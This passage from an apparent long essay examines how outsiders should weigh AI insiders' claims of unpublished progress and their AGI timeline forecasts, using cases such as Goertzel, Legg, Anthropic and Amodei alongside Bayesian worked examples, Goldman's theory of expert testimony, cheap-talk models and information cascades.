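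In November 2023, a careful outsider should have thought it fairly likely that OpenAI had made real progress on mathematical reasoning, but should have barely changed their view on whether AGI was months away. LeCun was right that other laboratories were pursuing the same thing, but "nonsense" was too strong for a story whose main technical claim has held up well. The people who guessed at the method did only moderately well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with its weights and a paper. R1 performed about as well as o1 after reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek had also tried searching through lines of reasoning and scoring each step, without much success. This doesn't show how OpenAI built o1, but it does show that outsiders could be right that a hidden advance was real and still be wrong about what it was.

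### Ben Goertzel's ten years

Unlike these groups, Ben Goertzel publicly tied his unpublished work to a date for AGI. In the late 1990s he helped found Webmind, a New York company that tried to build a thinking machine and ran out of money in 2001. He then started a smaller company, Novamente. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

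Goertzel planned to combine several kinds of AI, including logical reasoning with probabilities and programs that evolve, in a single system with a shared store of knowledge. Outsiders could read general descriptions of the design and watch demonstrations of virtual pets that learned tricks, but they couldn't inspect most of the code. In 2008, Novamente released a large part of it as the basis of OpenCog, a project anyone could join. In 2014, Goertzel and two colleagues published the design in two long volumes.

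By then a sceptic could examine nearly all of the work, but nobody used it to build AGI. The ten years ended in 2016. A later OpenCog plan aimed for human-level AGI around 2020, and that date also passed. The systems that have since done so much in mathematics and programming came mainly from training very large neural networks, which was not central to Goertzel's design.

It would be unfair to mark the 2006 forecast as simply wrong, because it was conditional on "really, really" trying. Goertzel was describing what a serious, well-funded effort could achieve, and his projects never had more than a tiny fraction of what the leading companies now spend. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met, and nobody can say how much effort would have met this one. If he had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2016 with funding of $20 million a year, a funder could at least have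 disputed the numbers.

A careful outsider in 2006 should have put the chance of AGI from Novamente within ten years at a few per cent at most. The secrecy hardly mattered, because anyone could see that a virtual dog that fetches a ball was far from a machine that outthinks people, and the private code would have had to be astonishing to make up the difference. Goertzel was more right about the goal than about the date. He helped make "artificial general intelligence" a common term when most researchers avoided the subject.

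### Why these cases give no base rate

These four cases don't give a meaningful success rate. OpenAI's breakthrough was probably real, MIRI's research failed, Goertzel's prediction had not come true by its date, and Lenat's programs worked but didn't lead where people hoped. That makes perhaps one claim in four that came true, or two if the tournament wins count.

The number of claims that turned out to be right depends on which ones are scored. The claim that Eurisko could win a war game was true, but the claim that it could keep improving itself was false. Q\* was an advance in mathematical reasoning, as claimed, but the claim that it was a known threat to humanity did not hold up. No one in these cases published an unconditional probability of AGI by a stated date, so none of the forecasts can be given a Brier score, even those made decades ago.

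These cases are also not a representative sample. People know about them because something unusual preserved the evidence. Lenat's files survived in an archive, MIRI chose to announce a failure, somebody leaked the name Q\* during a boardroom crisis, and Goertzel liked giving talks. A group that privately told its funders about a breakthrough in 2015, found a bug six months later and dropped the subject would have left no public record. Haase remarked in 1987 that researchers usually dropped AI projects after a brief period of attention, and that Lenat's effort to explain what had gone wrong with AM was a novelty. McDermott had complained in 1976 that the field badly needed carefully documented failures.

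The missing cases could bias the count in either direction. Suppose people make 100 claims from unpublished work, and 10 are true. If the true ones become famous products, the public might remember 9 of them and 9 of the 90 false ones, and conclude that half of such claims come true. But people may instead forget that a product on sale was once a rumour, and retell the embarrassing failures for years. If they remember 2 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones, the success rate looks like about 4% instead of the real 10%.

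In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues measured how much selective reporting had distorted the published evidence on antidepressants. They compared published trials with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covered every trial that companies had registered with it. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as though they had succeeded. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive. Turner's team could correct the figure because companies had to register trials with the FDA before knowing the results, but nobody keeps a list like that for claims about AI.

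## Do people inside AI companies forecast progress better than people outside?

Outsiders who don't know how often past claims came true might trust the dates predicted by people at the leading companies more than anyone else's, because those people have seen more. How reliable this rule is depends partly on how far ahead those people are forecasting and partly on why they went to work there.

### Fermi's three months and Fermi's three years

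Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that outsiders can't predict when a breakthrough will happen. One happens when the best-informed people in the world know enough to make it, but outsiders judge by how hard the problem looks to them, and it looks harder to them than to the leading project.

His main example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in a Chicago squash court in December 1942. Three months earlier, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away, because he was running the project and could see how to build the reactor. A physicist who knew nothing about the project could easily have still thought it was fifty years away.

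Even the people closest to a project can badly misjudge its progress. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky believed that in 1940, two years before the reactor worked, Fermi still thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away if it was possible at all, but Yudkowsky said he had lost the citation. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

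One reader of the essay explained why a mistake like Wright's needn't be foolish. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls. After 100 failures they should still expect to need 20 more, and the same is true just before the roll that succeeds. If research is like this, an insider can't predict which roll will succeed either. But they may learn something valuable, such as that the die now has six sides, and they should then expect to need 6 more rolls instead of 20.

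These cases suggest that insiders have a large advantage when forecasting a few months ahead and a much smaller one when forecasting several years ahead. Yudkowsky thought confident predictions of timing were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He also doubted outsiders could identify anyone who could do better, since enthusiasts and sceptics are always making confident predictions too.

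Another commenter thought the essay underestimated what outsiders can infer. Outsiders can't rule out a powerful AI in a secret laboratory at Google or Baidu by reading published research, but seeing no sign of one is weak evidence that none exists.

### Who goes to work on AGI

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend their careers on it. Suppose five equally well-informed researchers expect it in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, and only those with dates before 2045 go to work on it. The people working on AGI will expect it in 2035 on average, 15 years earlier than the average of 2050 for all five. This gap comes from who chose to work on AGI, not from private information or bad reasoning. *Thoughts on short timelines* raises the same worry about the effective altruism movement, many of whose members try to prevent disasters from AI. Its members who expect AGI soon are much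 more likely to spend years thinking and talking about it.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such a gap in public predictions that MIRI had collected. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives each group's median prediction for the first year in which human-level AI would be more likely than not to exist. The table covers predictions made since 2000, and the counts come from AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

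| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

About 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offered three possible explanations: AGI researchers might know more, they might be overconfident about their own projects, or optimists might be more likely to enter the field. Grace tried to use the shapes of the groups' prediction curves to distinguish these explanations, but all three would produce similar curves.

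The data are limited. The predictions were made over at least 12 years, so some people had seen much more progress than others. A colleague of Grace's sorted the predictors into groups quickly, using personal knowledge and some Googling, and probably already knew some of the dates they had predicted. People who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. In those years, working on AGI rarely meant working at a leading company with secret results, because DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. So the comparison is mostly between people with different goals, rather than between people with and without unpublished evidence.

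AI Impacts concluded that experts' predictions were probably too early, perhaps by decades. Progress since then has fit the AGI researchers' predictions better than that conclusion. As of 2026, a date of 2033 looks far more plausible than 2051, though optimists could also look right by luck.

Once people join a company, other pressures may keep their predicted dates early. Taylor's argument about money applies to anyone who owns shares in an AI company. Colleagues can also reinforce one another's views. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) suspected that very high estimates of the danger from AI came partly from which arguments people discover and pass on. Predicted dates could be skewed in the same way in an office where everyone has heard the case for 2027 but nobody has had much reason to work out the case for 2045.

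### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has one of the longest forecasting records of any insider. At the end of 2009, he predicted in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that "roughly human level AGI" would most likely arrive in 2025. The average of his forecast was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he told an interviewer that the chance of human-level machine intelligence was 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe.

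Legg attached no test to "roughly human level", and he predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. According to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, he said in December 2025 that "minimal AGI" was still one to five years away, and probably about two. Of his 2011 probabilities, only the 10% chance by 2018 can be scored so far. It gives a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent but wasn't very hard to achieve. His 50% chance by 2028 can't be scored for another two years, but it looks much better than most forecasts of its time.

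Some of his supporting predictions can now be checked. He expected the fastest supercomputer to perform about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. The record that year was a little under half of that, and a machine passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. At the end of 2011 he also expected that within eight years a single system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022, about two years late. Both predictions were slightly too early, but much closer than a sceptic would have guessed.

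It's hard to attribute any of this to hidden evidence. In the 2009 post, Legg reasoned from published neuroscience and the growth of computing power, which he plotted on a graph. He thought the hardest remaining problem was copying what the brain's cortex does, and hoped that methods such as deep belief networks would solve it. Those networks were an early form of deep learning, but today's leading models use a different design.

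Colleagues can seem to confirm a forecast, as a small example from the comments under the post shows. Carl Shulman, who also writes about the future of AI, asked why other people with similar knowledge disagreed with such a confident range. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that selection bias was quite likely, both in whom he asked and in who studies these subjects. Shulman then named someone who disagreed very strongly, Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with expertise in AI and neuroscience.

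### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House's science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a post about the submission, Anthropic used stronger words: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Only the second statement is much of a forecast, because the first would be compatible with almost any outcome.

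Both documents define powerful AI as AI with "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". It must also be able to use all the software and devices that a person doing digital work can use, work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

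Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety at a nonprofit, turned Anthropic's forecast into a test in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He reasoned that AI fitting Anthropic's description of powerful AI could do virtually all AI research without human help, and most other remote research and office work. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast would be false. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

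Greenblatt's main reason was that the forecast required much faster progress than the public trends showed. METR's trend suggested that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 16 hours. He estimated that for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would have to make a company's research engineers five times as fast by September 2026 and take over virtually all of their work by December.

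By the spring of 2026 he expected faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he estimated that public models could already succeed half the time at some tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He had expected AI to handle tasks of this kind that were about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests, but the true figure seemed to be about 20 times. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He didn't go higher partly because the models still had poor judgement about which ideas to pursue.

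As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast has neither come true nor failed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets the forecast's standard in mathematics, but its definition of powerful AI covers most disciplines. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still places powerful AI in the future. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that it was likely if AI kept improving at its established rate for "only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In September he argued that slowing down might buy an extra year or two before models reached "critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The original date now looks a little early, but Greenblatt's 6% looks too low. He thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about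 70%, which is roughly the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic in November. If both estimates are about right, Anthropic was close to the schedule that Greenblatt had considered so unlikely, though help with other parts of the research could also explain the figure.

Anthropic never gave a probability, but Greenblatt took "we expect" to mean about 50%, against his own 6%. This allows the same comparison Christiano made for the Olympiad. If powerful AI arrives in time, Anthropic's standing should rise about eightfold relative to Greenblatt's (50 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.3). If it doesn't, Greenblatt's should rise about 1.9-fold relative to Anthropic's (94 ÷ 50).

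Even an eightfold rise would reflect the company's judgement as a whole, not its private evidence specifically. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Jack Clark who expected powerful AI this soon, although many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. People with access to much the same results predicted different dates, so the results can't have settled the question.

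Clark has since made a forecast that will be easier to score. In May 2026 he gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Greenblatt had given a similar event a chance of just under 30%. If it happens, a 60% forecast will score 0.16 and a 30% forecast will score 0.49. If it doesn't, they will score 0.36 and 0.09.

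### Amodei on AI-written code

In March 2025 Amodei also made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code that anyone produced.

On that reading, the forecast failed. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and at most a quarter of the code that went into products. A chatbot's interpretation of industry surveys is weak evidence by itself, but Microsoft's chief executive had said that April that AI generated only about 30% of his company's code (cited in Fortune, 2026).

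In October 2025 Amodei defended a narrower version of the forecast, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*). Greenblatt doubted even this in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. By January 2026 Anthropic was saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code behind its own new versions, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026).

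A blogger at Daring Fireball had marked the forecast in a calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. When the day came, *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that AI probably was writing 90% or more of all new code, partly because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written.

| Was AI writing 90% of it? | September 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All new code | No | Possibly |
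| Anthropic's code | Probably not | Yes, by the company's account |

Amodei's forecast was therefore a few months too early for his own company, and perhaps half a year or more too early for everyone else. Insiders see in their own workplace what will later happen in others, but they can easily misjudge how long other people will take to catch up. The share of code written by AI was also a poor guide to the pace of research. In late 2025 Anthropic's staff thought Claude was making them only 20% to 40% faster, although it probably wrote most of their code.

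Amodei is fairly satisfied with his record. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is impressive accuracy for a forecast made ten years ahead, but a two-year error is longer than the whole period covered by a forecast made in March 2025 about late 2026.

### How outsiders did with public evidence

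Outsiders have made larger mistakes, many of them in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters put the chance of AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 below 10%. Both groups were also too pessimistic about three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI had achieved by mid-2025, and the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. The experts did better on all four questions.

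AI researchers have also sometimes expected progress too soon. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier survey in which researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. They expected AI to provide telephone banking as well as a person by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023, but the article counted neither as achieved when it was written. It also warned that deciding when AI first did something is hard and subjective.

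The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for the full automation of every occupation until 2116. The two events sound almost the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, almost four times the gap between the AGI researchers and the other AI researchers in MIRI's collection. An earlier survey had a similar gap between the two questions, and one of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested a reason. People had to give dates for several particular occupations before giving one for all occupations, and may have felt that each harder job had to come later than the last.

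*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal version of that survey, says that researchers' familiarity with AI puts them in a good position to make "educated guesses". Many such guesses have changed quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. The AI Futures Project reported that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

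The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, LEAP, that may produce a better record. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes its latest round, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted when AGI will arrive and how quickly METR's time horizons will grow. The round also repeated a question from the first round, in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The time-horizon forecasts are especially useful because it will be possible to check them, and so to see who forecasts well, before the AGI question is settled.

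### When people misjudged their own work

Insiders often rely on an impression that AI is speeding up their work. In early 2025, METR tested how accurate such impressions were. It had 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects complete 246 real tasks, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each one.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

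The programmers in METR's study expected AI to speed up their work, but it slowed them down. Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result, and they expected AI to save 39% and 38% of the time, respectively.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models no longer seem to slow programmers down and appear to make them materially faster. METR could no longer measure the effect reliably with the same kind of trial, because some people refused to take part or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on a single task a poor measure. The real speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed.

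The trial is still a good reason not to treat an insider's impression as a measurement. A programmer at an AI company may be right that AI now saves time but badly wrong about how much, and forecasts of when AI will automate research depend heavily on that amount.

### Separating the evidence from the people

None of these comparisons isolates the value of private evidence. Anthropic's leaders differ from Greenblatt in what they have seen, but also in their incentives, colleagues and general optimism. If they turn out to be right, any of these differences could be the reason. The tournament compared experts with superforecasters and did not compare people who had seen unreleased models with people who hadn't.

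A better study would ask the same people the same questions before and after they saw the unpublished results. An AI company could do this with its new staff by collecting their forecasts before their first day and again a month later. If the second set scored better, and a similar group outside the company hadn't improved over the same month, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the private evidence helped. The new staff might also have adopted their colleagues' dates, and the company could check for this by showing some of them the results before they met the team.

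The release of GPT-4 gives a rough idea of what such a study might find. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and released it in March 2023. An employee who tried it that August saw it about seven months before the public did. Researchers' median date changed by 13 years between surveys in 2022 and 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If those models caused much of the change, the employee could have made a similar adjustment months before the researchers did. But trying the model showed the employee only what OpenAI had already built. They still had to guess, like everyone else, how long the next steps would take.

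## How much should a report of unseen evidence change an outsider's estimate?

The employee who tried GPT-4 in August 2022 had at least used the model, while an outsider who hears about an unreleased model has only an insider's description. To use that description in a forecast, the outsider has to estimate how likely it is to be accurate and how much such a result would change the expected date of AGI. The outsider can make the first estimate with Bayes' rule, but people often forget to make the second.

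### Two worked examples

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Suppose an unknown group says it has a secret method that will lead to AGI within ten years. Before the announcement, an outsider would have given the group a 1 in 1,000 chance of having such a method, or odds of 1 to 999. A group with such a method would announce it 50% of the time, and a group without one would make the same claim 5% of the time, out of dishonesty or wishful thinking. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50 ÷ 5 = 10. Multiplying the original odds by 10 gives 10 to 999, or about a 1% chance that the group has the method.

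Suppose also that AGI within ten years is 90% likely if the group has the method and 20% likely if it doesn't. Before the announcement, the outsider's forecast was 0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 20%, or just over 20%. The announcement makes it ten times as likely that the group has the method, but raises the forecast only to 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 20%, or about 21%.

Suppose a leading company says that its unreleased model is a major advance. It has made such advances before, so the outsider starts at even odds. Companies are often enthusiastic about ordinary models, so suppose the company would say this 30% of the time if it was false and 90% of the time if it was true. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability that the model is a major advance rises from 50% to 75%. If AGI by some date is 60% likely with the advance and 30% likely without it, the outsider's forecast of AGI by that date rises from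 45% to about 53%.

The company's claim had the smaller likelihood ratio but moved the forecast twelve times as far, because it started from a much higher probability. The change in a forecast is the change in the claim's probability multiplied by the difference between the forecast if the claim is true and the forecast if it is false. For the company's claim, that is 25% of 30 points, or 7.5 points. The exact likelihood ratio has little effect on this forecast. A ratio of 2 would have given 50%, a ratio of 5 would have given 55%, and complete certainty about the advance would have given 60%.

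A report of unseen evidence should change an outsider's estimate less if the estimate comes from extending a trend, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. That trend comes from a series of models built with methods that were secret at first. Anyone who extends it already assumes that companies will keep finding new methods, so news of another secret one may only confirm that progress is continuing at the expected rate.

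### Taylor's argument from 2022

Jessica Taylor returned to the subject in a 2022 online discussion, with an argument that mostly concerns claims like the unknown group's. Taylor thought outsiders should put the chance that a particular AI researcher has secrets likely to produce AGI at about zero, unless they have further evidence. Many people in the field say they have such secrets, and many of them have done somewhat impressive work, but nothing close to what would make the claim plausible.

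Suppose 500 researchers each say they have a secret that will produce AGI within ten years, and at most one of them is right. The average claimant's chance of being right is then at most 1 in 500, or 0.2%, however sincere they all sound. Multiplying this figure by a likelihood ratio would count the same evidence twice, because it is already the chance for someone who has made the claim. The same count can be used to check the 1% from the first worked example. If 1% were right for all 500 claimants, we would expect five of them to have the secret. An outsider who finds that absurd should have started with a lower estimate or used a smaller ratio.

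The number of groups making such claims is a weaker reason to doubt the leading companies. There are only a few of them, and several can be right at once, because they often work on the same ideas. Most of their claims are also more modest. A company that reports a major advance isn't saying that the advance alone will produce AGI.

Another participant replied that secretive researchers might still deserve funding, because some ideas may be too dangerous to spread and somebody should be able to work on them without showing the results to everyone. The participant compared this to academic tenure, which lets a professor pursue a subject for years without defending each step, and thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had earned something similar by showing in public writing that he understood the alignment problem. But other people wouldn't have to trust such researchers' opinions or follow their instructions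 when these were based on hidden work. Taylor didn't object to the funding, but thought nobody should plan around a person's secret without a particular reason to think that the person really had it and that it was important.

Deciding to fund a project takes less confidence than changing a forecast substantially. If a project has a 1% chance of producing something worth $1 billion, its expected value is $10 million, so a funder can reasonably spend $1 million on it. The same 1% barely changed the forecast in the worked example.

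Keeping the decisions apart is harder in practice. The participant who proposed tenure admitted that it fits badly with people's intuitions about status, since anyone important enough to receive it will seem worth listening to. Tenure also rewards people for claiming to have dangerous secrets. In the worked example, if funding led groups with nothing to make the announcement 25% of the time instead of 5%, the announcement's likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2.

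### Alvin Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a similar problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by qualified people (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

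Unlike Goldman's novice, who can often read an expert's reasons but can't judge them, an AI researcher at a university could probably judge Anthropic's reasons if they were published. The researcher is more like the juror in another case Goldman discusses, who didn't see the crime but can ask whether each eyewitness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman also describes someone resting in a parked car with their eyes shut who hears a voice describing the passing traffic. They have some reason to believe it until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. An OpenAI employee who describes an unreleased Anthropic model may not have seen it either, so it is worth finding out what an insider has actually seen.

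Secrecy does the most damage to outsiders' ability to judge experts by their arguments. Novices who can't follow the details of a debate can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thought this could be a sign of greater expertise, though he warned that smooth talkers can fake it. An insider with secret evidence can respond to any objection by saying that the answer is confidential, and the audience can't tell whether an answer exists. But secrecy doesn't excuse a forecaster from explaining the public part of the argument, such as why a faster training method would bring AGI by 2030 rather than 2040.

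Agreement from other experts is also harder to use, because only insiders have seen the evidence and they may all have the same source. Outsiders can still consider a researcher's credentials and other experts' appraisals of them, but these mainly show that the researcher is competent, and even a famous researcher can be wrong about a particular experiment.

Interests are usually public, so an outsider can still look for them. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Researchers reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. By the same logic, bad news from a company about its own product deserves more weight than good news. The comparison was possible because some of the studies had neutral funders. If everyone who has seen an unreleased model works for the company that built it, outsiders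 have no neutral group to compare those employees with. Goldman also notes that researchers across a whole field may exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, when they are competing for money.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check. An astronomer who keeps getting such questions right must know something. Goldman added that some successes are much harder to explain by luck than others. A yes-or-no prediction may be a lucky guess, but nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by guessing the steps. On this view, the leading companies' records as builders are far more impressive than their records as forecasters, so outsiders have good reason to believe the companies when they say that a model works, but much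 less reason to believe the date they expect for the next one.

Some philosophers doubt that methods like Goldman's work. A 2024 critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that novices can't settle a technical question themselves but argues that judging the experts won't reliably lead them to a better-justified answer either. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". For secret evidence, his list is more useful for estimating the size of a likelihood ratio than for deciding whom to believe. A report from someone who saw the experiment, has no stake in it and has been right before might deserve a ratio of 10, while a report from someone who heard about it from a colleague and owns shares in the company might deserve 1.5.

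### Why interested speakers convey less

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how a speaker's interests limit what a listener can learn from cheap talk, the economic term for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check.

Suppose the size of a company's hidden advance is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants an accurate estimate, but the company wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high. If the public believed the company's reports, a company with an advance of 40 would report 50. The public would learn to subtract 10, the company would add another 10 in response, and soon the public could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

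A vaguer statement can still be informative. Suppose the company says only "modest" or "major", and everyone understands that "modest" means below 30. The public will estimate 15 after hearing "modest" and 65 after hearing "major", the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with an advance of exactly 30 would like the public to think 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it does equally well with either word. A company with a smaller advance does better saying "modest" and one with a larger advance does better saying "major", so the public can believe either word even though the company would like to exaggerate.

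*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky 2024), gives the formula for such ranges. In this example, a company that wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points could credibly use five levels instead of two, while one that wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more couldn't convey anything. A speaker who wants the same response whatever the facts are can't convey anything either, so the enthusiasm of a founder who always wants investors to say yes has a likelihood ratio of 1.

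A speaker who exaggerates can sometimes still be informative about comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe the answer, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a company that exaggerates all its progress might still be believable when it says it is moving faster in mathematics than in robotics, unless investors care more about one field.

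*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports that volunteers in laboratory tests conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, as Crawford and Sobel had predicted, but that their messages were still a little more honest and informative than the theory implies. The volunteers were playing for small stakes, so the result may not carry over to a company with billions of dollars to raise.

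Most real statements have some consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a range. The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models are at the other end, because they can hide facts but can't lie about them. Anthropic's S-1 is somewhere in between, because investors can sue over false statements. A remark on a podcast is close to cheap talk. A researcher who resigns over a danger gives up a salary, which is hard to explain unless the researcher believes the danger is real, but that belief could still be wrong.

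### Counting the people who agree

Suppose five insiders say that an unreleased model is a major advance, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they reached this view independently, the ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and an outsider who thought the claim was 10% likely should now think it about 96% likely. But if four of them are repeating what the fifth told them, the combined ratio is still 3, and the outsider should end at 25%.

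Goldman used Bayes' rule to prove that when followers believe whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence for the guru's claims, even though they are exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true of a colleague who passes on only 40% of what an insider says, if the colleague is as likely to pass on the false parts as the true ones. The colleague's agreement adds evidence when they are more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one, either because they have evidence of their own or because they have tested the insider's reasons.

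Most agreement falls between these extremes. Suppose four colleagues separately check the first insider's claim, and each would endorse it 90% of the time if it was true and 60% of the time if it was false. Each endorsement has a ratio of 1.5, so the five reports together have a ratio of 3 × 1.5⁴, or about 15.

Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of agreement they have. Suppose each insider would make the claim 60% of the time if it was true and 20% of the time if it was false, which gives the ratio of 3. The five either speak independently or all repeat one of them. Unanimity is then much more likely among people who are copying. Even if the claim is true, five independent insiders would all make it only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), compared with 60% for five who share a source. Unanimity is therefore itself a sign of copying, and the combined ratio depends heavily on how sure the outsider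 was beforehand that the five were independent:

| Prior probability that the five are independent | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 36 |
| 100% | 243 |

Two reports that are certainly independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9. An outsider who is 90% sure that five people are independent should give their agreement less weight than that.

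Five people can also form their views separately and still share a mistake. If they all watched the same experiment, their agreement is good evidence that it took place and that the company described it fairly. But if the test answers had leaked into the training data, all five would have seen the same inflated score. Their agreement also does little to show that the experiment was representative, and even less to show that it supports a particular date for AGI.

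### Information cascades

Sensible, honest people can still end up agreeing for bad reasons. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described how this happens when people see what others do but not why. An information cascade begins when the next person's best choice is to follow the others, whatever their own evidence suggests.

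*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review by three of the same economists and a colleague, explains it with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose each of them is deciding whether to change careers because AGI may come soon. At first they all think "soon" and "late" are equally likely, and each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

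Ann's hint is "soon", so she changes careers. Bob can infer her hint from her choice. If his own hint is also "soon", he follows her. If it is "late", the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that Ann and Bob have both changed careers, and Carol's hint is "late". She knows what Ann's hint was and that Bob's was probably the same, although he may have tossed a coin. Their two choices have a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of "soon", and her own hint has a ratio of about 2.3 against it, so she should follow them despite her own evidence.

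Carol would have done the same if her hint had been "soon", so the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person is in Carol's position, and so is everyone after them. Even if a thousand people change careers, an outsider who watches them all should still use a ratio of about 3.

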